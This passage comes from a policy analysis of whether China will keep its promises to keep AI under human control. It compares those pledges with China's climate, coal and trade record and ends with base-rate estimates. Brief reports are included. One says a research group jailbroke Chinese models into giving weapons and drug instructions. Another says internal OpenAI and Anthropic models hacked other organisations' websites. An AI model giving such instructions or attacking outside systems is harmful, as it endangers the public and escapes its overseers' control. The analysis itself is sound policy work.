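| Investment in AI companies | National AI fund, set up in January 2025 | 60 billion yuan |
| Cloud computing and AI infrastructure | Alibaba, over three years from 2025 | At least 380 billion yuan |
| Capital spending, mostly for AI | ByteDance, reported plan for 2026 | About 160 billion yuan |
| AI safety | Government and companies | No published total |

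The lack of a total doesn't prove that China spends little. Safety spending goes mainly to salaries and computing time, and companies rarely report it separately. Safety work also overlaps with ordinary engineering, since a team that stops a chatbot from leaking customers' data protects both the public and the product. American companies don't publish reliable totals either.

If Alibaba set aside 1% of the spending in its three-year plan for safety, that would be 3.8 billion yuan, roughly four times what Britain initially gave its AI safety institute. The Chinese government could show it was serious about safety by announcing a similar sum, or by requiring the companies it funds to report what they spend on it.

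## Whether the record carries over to AI

Few analysts have compared China's climate record with its AI promises. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, came closest in late 2025. He warned against assuming, as some scientists do, that China is a natural leader on AI governance in the way that it is an indispensable partner on the environment. But his article has only a sentence or two on the environmental record, about how companies and officials flouted environmental rules during the boom of the 1990s and 2000s.

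Other writers compare AI agreements with climate treaties in general. An article in Tech Policy Press treats the climate talks as a warning, because governments needed 21 years of conferences to reach the Paris Agreement, whose emission cuts are not binding. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* is more hopeful, because countries managed to sign binding treaties on another divisive subject. Neither article examines which promises China kept.

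### What a precise AI promise would be worth

Allen argued that China rarely makes a climate commitment it doesn't understand or intend to keep. If Beijing treats AI the same way, a precise AI promise should be taken seriously, and vague wording would mean its leaders have not yet decided to do anything specific. Good Authority's *China updates its climate commitments, in disappointing fashion* (2025), an article on a political science website, likewise concluded that China "routinely does underpromise and overdeliver".

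On this view, Beijing has not yet made a promise about controlling AI that it could clearly break. Xi came closest in July 2026, when he called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to keep AI under human control. A government can fund and build such systems, but Xi gave no date and named no agency. MIRI, an American institute that wants governments to stop the race to build superintelligence, lists the speech among encouraging statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

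A precise promise can still fail, as the carbon-intensity target for 2021–25 and the $200 billion purchase promise did.

Vague wording is weaker evidence of a lack of commitment on AI than on coal. Officials know how many coal plants they approve, so Xi could have put a number on "strictly control". There is no agreed way to measure whether an advanced AI system is under control. Zeng Yi, one of the leaders of China's AI safety association, said in April 2026 that there was no "practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough", according to MIRI. A government that promises only what it can deliver could not promise to keep superintelligence safe, but it could promise steps towards that, such as testing models before release. Setting dates for such steps would be much better evidence of Beijing's commitment than more speeches about human control.

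### Whether Beijing could make companies comply

China has enforced bans quickly once its leaders chose to, as with ivory and fentanyl-type drugs. AI looks easier to control than coal in one respect. All 31 provincial-level governments could push for coal plants, but only a few Chinese companies have the chips and engineers to build the most advanced models.

Beijing also has experience regulating AI companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called China's AI rules the world's most extensive and detailed, and pointed out that mandatory registration and testing "didn't dramatically slow down innovation". Officials therefore can't easily argue that any test before release would ruin the industry.

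However, companies seem most careful about what the regulator cares about most. Colville's group got DeepSeek's R1 and a leading Alibaba model to give instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and explosives in about five minutes, using a simple trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. Britain's AI safety institute, by contrast, found that some models took up to seven hours to break. One group's informal test is limited evidence, and people can still trick models from every country. But the regulator already makes companies prove that their chatbots refuse forbidden questions, so it probably could have closed this gap by giving dangerous instructions the same priority as political speech.

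The advantage of having few developers also shrinks once a company releases its model as open weights. Colville notes that Beijing has treated open-source software as a key strategy since the 14th five-year plan. In November 2025 Xi told APEC leaders that China would deepen open-source cooperation with the world, so restricting these releases now would be awkward.

The promises China has kept usually had a clear body in charge, and its AI promises still lack one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists ministries, regulators, security agencies and the army among those with a stake in AI, but finds that none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. The powerful organisations lack people who can test models, because that expertise sits in organisations with little power. Asia Society argues that without a responsible agency,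 an endorsement from the top "produces a channel rather than a process". The United States has a similar problem, because its main testing centre relies on voluntary agreements and can't block a release.

The Party's 2024 decision to set up AI oversight shows why China's AI pledges are hard to judge. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, many observers expected it to produce an institute that would test advanced models. In 2025 the new association had no dedicated staff and no Chinese-language website. The Party's deadline is three years away, so it could still create a proper regulator.

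### Fear of losing control and fear of falling behind

The Communist Party has its own reason to keep AI under control. Its leaders broke a treaty on Hong Kong when they thought they were losing power there. An AI system that nobody could stop might threaten their power far more, so they may not need pressure from abroad to act.

But China's leaders have not always acted on dangers to their own country. *U.S. withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) described China as one of the countries most vulnerable to climate change. Provinces still approved a wave of new coal plants, because imminent power cuts seemed more urgent than a warmer climate in 2050. Loss of control over AI may also seem distant, and Chinese restraint alone would not protect China from an American system.

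Many people in China also distrust the American warnings. On 14 September, a Foreign Ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering", according to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026). George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that Xi sees AI as a "once-in-a-lifetime chance to reshape the technological balance of power". Paul Triolo, another consultant, thought Xi did want a serious dialogue on the safety of advanced models. Xi may well want both, and the coal record suggests that China would choose the more urgent goal if they conflicted.

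China's best-kept climate promises also helped industries grow, whereas restraint on AI would slow an industry down. *Assessing China's New Climate Commitments*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, says of the 2035 climate targets that renewables have clearly won official support, but Beijing is still not announcing steps "that might entail economic pain". According to E3G, officials broke the coal promises because they put energy security and recovery from the pandemic first. Competition with the United States could override an AI promise as energy shortages overrode the coal promise, and the competition may last much longer than a shortage.

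A crisis could also affect AI policy differently from coal policy. Limits on energy use were blamed for some of the 2021 power cuts, which gave officials a reason to relax the limits. A serious AI accident in China would give them a reason to tighten control. If an American breakthrough alarmed Beijing first, officials would have more reason to loosen it.

Some AI safety work also involves building something. Beijing could promise testing centres, trained inspectors and computing power for safety research, and companies and universities would compete for the money. Chinese companies also gain from a reputation for safety. Colville quotes an official interpretation of China's AI safety framework, which says the framework will help "gain international trust" so that Chinese AI can expand abroad. This gives companies a good reason to make their products reliable, but a weak reason to delay a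 more powerful model.

Local governments could matter more once companies put AI to use, because Beijing can supervise the few companies that train the most powerful models more easily than thousands of local projects. Hello, a bike-sharing company, moved into self-driving cars in June 2025 and planned to have 70,000 of them on the road by 2027. Within months, one of its test cars ran over two pedestrians in Hunan province. An industry insider told a Chinese news site that the company could not have gathered enough road data in so little time. China has safety standards for such cars, but local officials also have a target for spreading AI through the economy.

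### What outsiders could observe

Scientists caught the illegal production of CFC-11 by measuring the air downwind of China, but they can't detect an AI training run that way. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that nobody can tell a compliant AI programme from one that breaks an agreement. Naval treaties could limit the tonnage of warships, but the number of parameters in a model (the values it learns in training) doesn't reliably show what it can do. If cheating can't be detected, a country that kept its word would fall behind one that cheated.

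How well outsiders could check an AI pledge depends on what Beijing promised. They could check some promises about models that companies release, but few about models that companies keep to themselves.

| Possible promise | What outsiders could check | What they could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Test every model before release | Whether the released model passes the same tests | Models that a company uses only internally |
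| Approve very large training runs in advance | The size and power use of data centres | What the computers are working on |
| Report serious incidents | Incidents that damage other people's systems | Incidents that engineers contain quietly |
| Limit what companies may do with untested models | Very little | Almost everything, unless inspectors or staff report it |

The second row resembles the problem with coal plants, where satellites can show that a plant exists but analysts need other data to estimate how much it runs. The last row is closer to the problem with HFC-23, where official figures were far below air measurements despite yearly inspections. AI inspectors would not have air measurements to check their results against.

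Companies can choose to tell the public about AI incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their internal models had hacked other organisations' websites, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. A Chinese promise to report such incidents would be more credible if staff could report them too, or if foreign experts could visit.

### What China did when the United States left the Paris Agreement

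Climate policy provides two natural tests of whether China keeps its promises when the United States abandons its own. On 1 June 2017 Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. The treaty did not allow it to leave formally until 2020, as Brookings' *China's perspective on the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* noted.

Xi had already said in Geneva that January that China would "fully honor its obligations". Swaine, an American specialist on China, found that after Trump's decision Chinese sources more often repeated that no country could stay "aloof and intact" from climate change. AFP (2017) reported that a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman promised "concrete action" and said China's own development required it. Beijing also reaffirmed its climate fund but was slow to pay out the money.

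Zhang and colleagues estimated what the American withdrawal would cost China. If the world has a fixed limit on emissions and the United States emits more, other countries have to emit less. In their model, China lost an extra $5–20 billion in 2030 if countries kept only their existing pledges, and $22–71 billion if the world still tried to limit warming to 2°C. The losses were largest when the United States made no emissions cuts.

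The paper advised Beijing to add no new commitments but to aim for the upper end of its existing ones, meaning an emissions peak before 2030 and a 65% cut in carbon intensity. Xi promised both in 2020. Six weeks before the American withdrawal took effect, he also went beyond this advice and promised carbon neutrality before 2060. A commentary in the South China Morning Post read this as China using climate policy as leverage in a contest with Washington. China did not reduce its pledges after the United States left, and the American absence may have made a bold pledge more attractive.

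Trump ordered a second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in January 2025. In April Xi said China would "not slow down its climate actions" (Murray, *Xi vows China will 'not slow down its climate actions'*). In September he announced China's 2035 targets, which included its first absolute limit on greenhouse gas emissions. But the limit was only 7–10% below the peak, and E3G considers a 30% cut necessary for 2°C. E3G thinks the American retreat and the European Union's delay in setting its own target discouraged Beijing from offering more. This is plausible, but their effect is hard to separate from that of Beijing's usual caution. Developers in China still added record wind and solar capacity that year.

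China kept its existing climate pledges after both US withdrawals from the Paris Agreement, but it raised its ambition sharply in 2020 and only a little in 2025. American behaviour had little effect on what China built, because Beijing wanted cleaner air, new industries and fewer oil imports anyway.

Public opinion probably did not push Beijing to retaliate either. In a survey experiment in China, Bernauer, Dong and colleagues found strong support for climate policy even if other countries did not reciprocate. *Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement* describes a later experiment that gave about 3,000 people in each of the two countries different information about other countries' behaviour. It found little sign that broken promises abroad would reduce support at home.

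Beijing treats talks differently from domestic policy. China suspended its climate talks with Washington over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, but its developers kept building solar farms. An alert system for AI incidents would be more like the climate talks, so Beijing could suspend it in the next dispute over Taiwan.

### If one country slowed AI first

Neither US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement shows what would happen if the United States slowed its AI development before China did. In 2017 and 2025 the United States stopped sharing the burden of cutting emissions, and China continued with climate policies that mostly suited it. If American companies slowed their AI development, China could gain by continuing at full speed and catching up.

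Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and both countries advance at the same rate. If the Americans halved their speed, Chinese companies would catch up in 16 months without going any faster. Beijing would not have to decide until then whether to slow down too or take the lead.

The United States and China made this kind of staggered deal on climate in 2014, when the United States promised emission cuts by 2025 and China promised only that its emissions would peak around 2030. Beijing might accept a similar AI deal that let it catch up before the limits applied. Washington would find that much harder to accept than the climate deal. In November 2026 Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported.

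Chinese reactions to calls for a joint slowdown have been hostile. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a "speed limit" on AI for both countries, while repeating that the United States should not sell China advanced chips. A professor at the University of Hong Kong told Forlini the letter was an attempt to "hang on to a vanishing market lead". *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, relayed Chinese experts' view that Americans for and against a slowdown both wanted to contain China. In *MAD problem*, Tong Zhao, an arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, says a longer-standing reason is that Chinese strategists tend to distrust agreements with a technologically stronger country, partly because of the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed in the 19th century.

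These were reactions to proposals. An actual slowdown might change some minds, because it would weaken the argument that safety is a trick to keep China behind, but no country has tried one yet. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training of their new models after their incidents in July, but they largely restarted once they had improved their safeguards. The two companies were fixing their own problems, so their pause is a poor guide to how Beijing would respond to a national policy.

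A trade would fit China's record better than a goodwill gesture. In the four cases where a promise probably changed what China did, another government had something to offer or withhold. On AI, Washington's main bargaining tool is advanced chips. But Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they could buy with a licence, because they were trying to build their own. If he is right, access to US chips is a weaker incentive than it was. Selling China more of them would also speed up the AI development that the deal was meant to slow.

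### A worked estimate

The count of 23 past promises can give a rough estimate of how likely China is to keep its promise that "AI must stay under human control", but the estimate depends on which of those promises are similar enough to compare.

Suppose Beijing announced that from January 2028 the Cyberspace Administration would refuse to register any model that fails published tests for loss of control. That would be a promise to hold back, with a set date and a clear agency in charge. The current promise has neither a date nor an agency.

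| Past promises used for comparison | Kept | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 23 | 9 of 23 | 39% |
| Clean energy and forest targets at home | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| **AI promise with a date and an agency** | | |
| Clear body in charge | 8 of 13 | 62% |
| Promises to hold back with a clear body | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| The same, but only those with a date | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| **AI promise as it is now** | | |
| Neither a number nor a date | 2 of 6 | 33% |
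| No clear body in charge | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Promises to hold back with no clear body | 0 of 5 | 0% |

Judging by China's solar farms, one would expect it to keep the AI promise, but judging by its coal plants, one would not. The clean energy targets are a poor comparison because officials and companies wanted to meet them anyway. The first version of the AI promise is most fairly compared with promises to hold back that had a clear responsible body, and the second with promises to hold back that had none.

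None out of five doesn't mean the chance is zero. A common correction for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which turns 0 of 5 into 1 of 7, or 14%, and 5 of 8 into 6 of 10, or 60%. The true rate could still be anywhere from zero to a little over 40% for 0 of 5, and from about 30% to 85% for 5 of 8.

The share of promises kept also depends on which cases are included and how they are judged. The eight promises with a clear body include the ivory ban and the fentanyl rule, which put a heavy burden on few people in China. Leaving those two out lowers the share from 5 of 8 to 3 of 6. Among the five promises without a clear body, it is arguable whether China kept the two on coal use and coal plants abroad. Counting them as kept, as Beijing would, raises the share from none to 2 of 5. "Human control" is even easier to reinterpret than "strictly limit", so officials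 will probably always be able to say they kept the current AI promise.

The estimate also changes if the question is whether the promise would affect what China does. Of the eight promises to hold back that had a clear body, China probably would not have done what it promised in three cases (the WTO rulings, the ivory ban and the fentanyl rule) without the pledge. That suggests a little under a 40% chance that an AI promise would make a difference, even one with a date and an agency.

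Naming an agency would not by itself raise China's chance of success from 14% to 60%, because the appointment would partly reflect a decision Beijing had already made to act.

The count also treats a promise as kept if China mostly kept it, as with the WTO rulings. That standard is reasonable for trade or emissions, where 90% compliance brings most of the benefit. But Xi has said AI should "always" remain under human control, and with a powerful enough system one failure could be too many. Even with a 95% chance of avoiding a serious failure each year, China would have only about a 60% chance of avoiding one for ten years.
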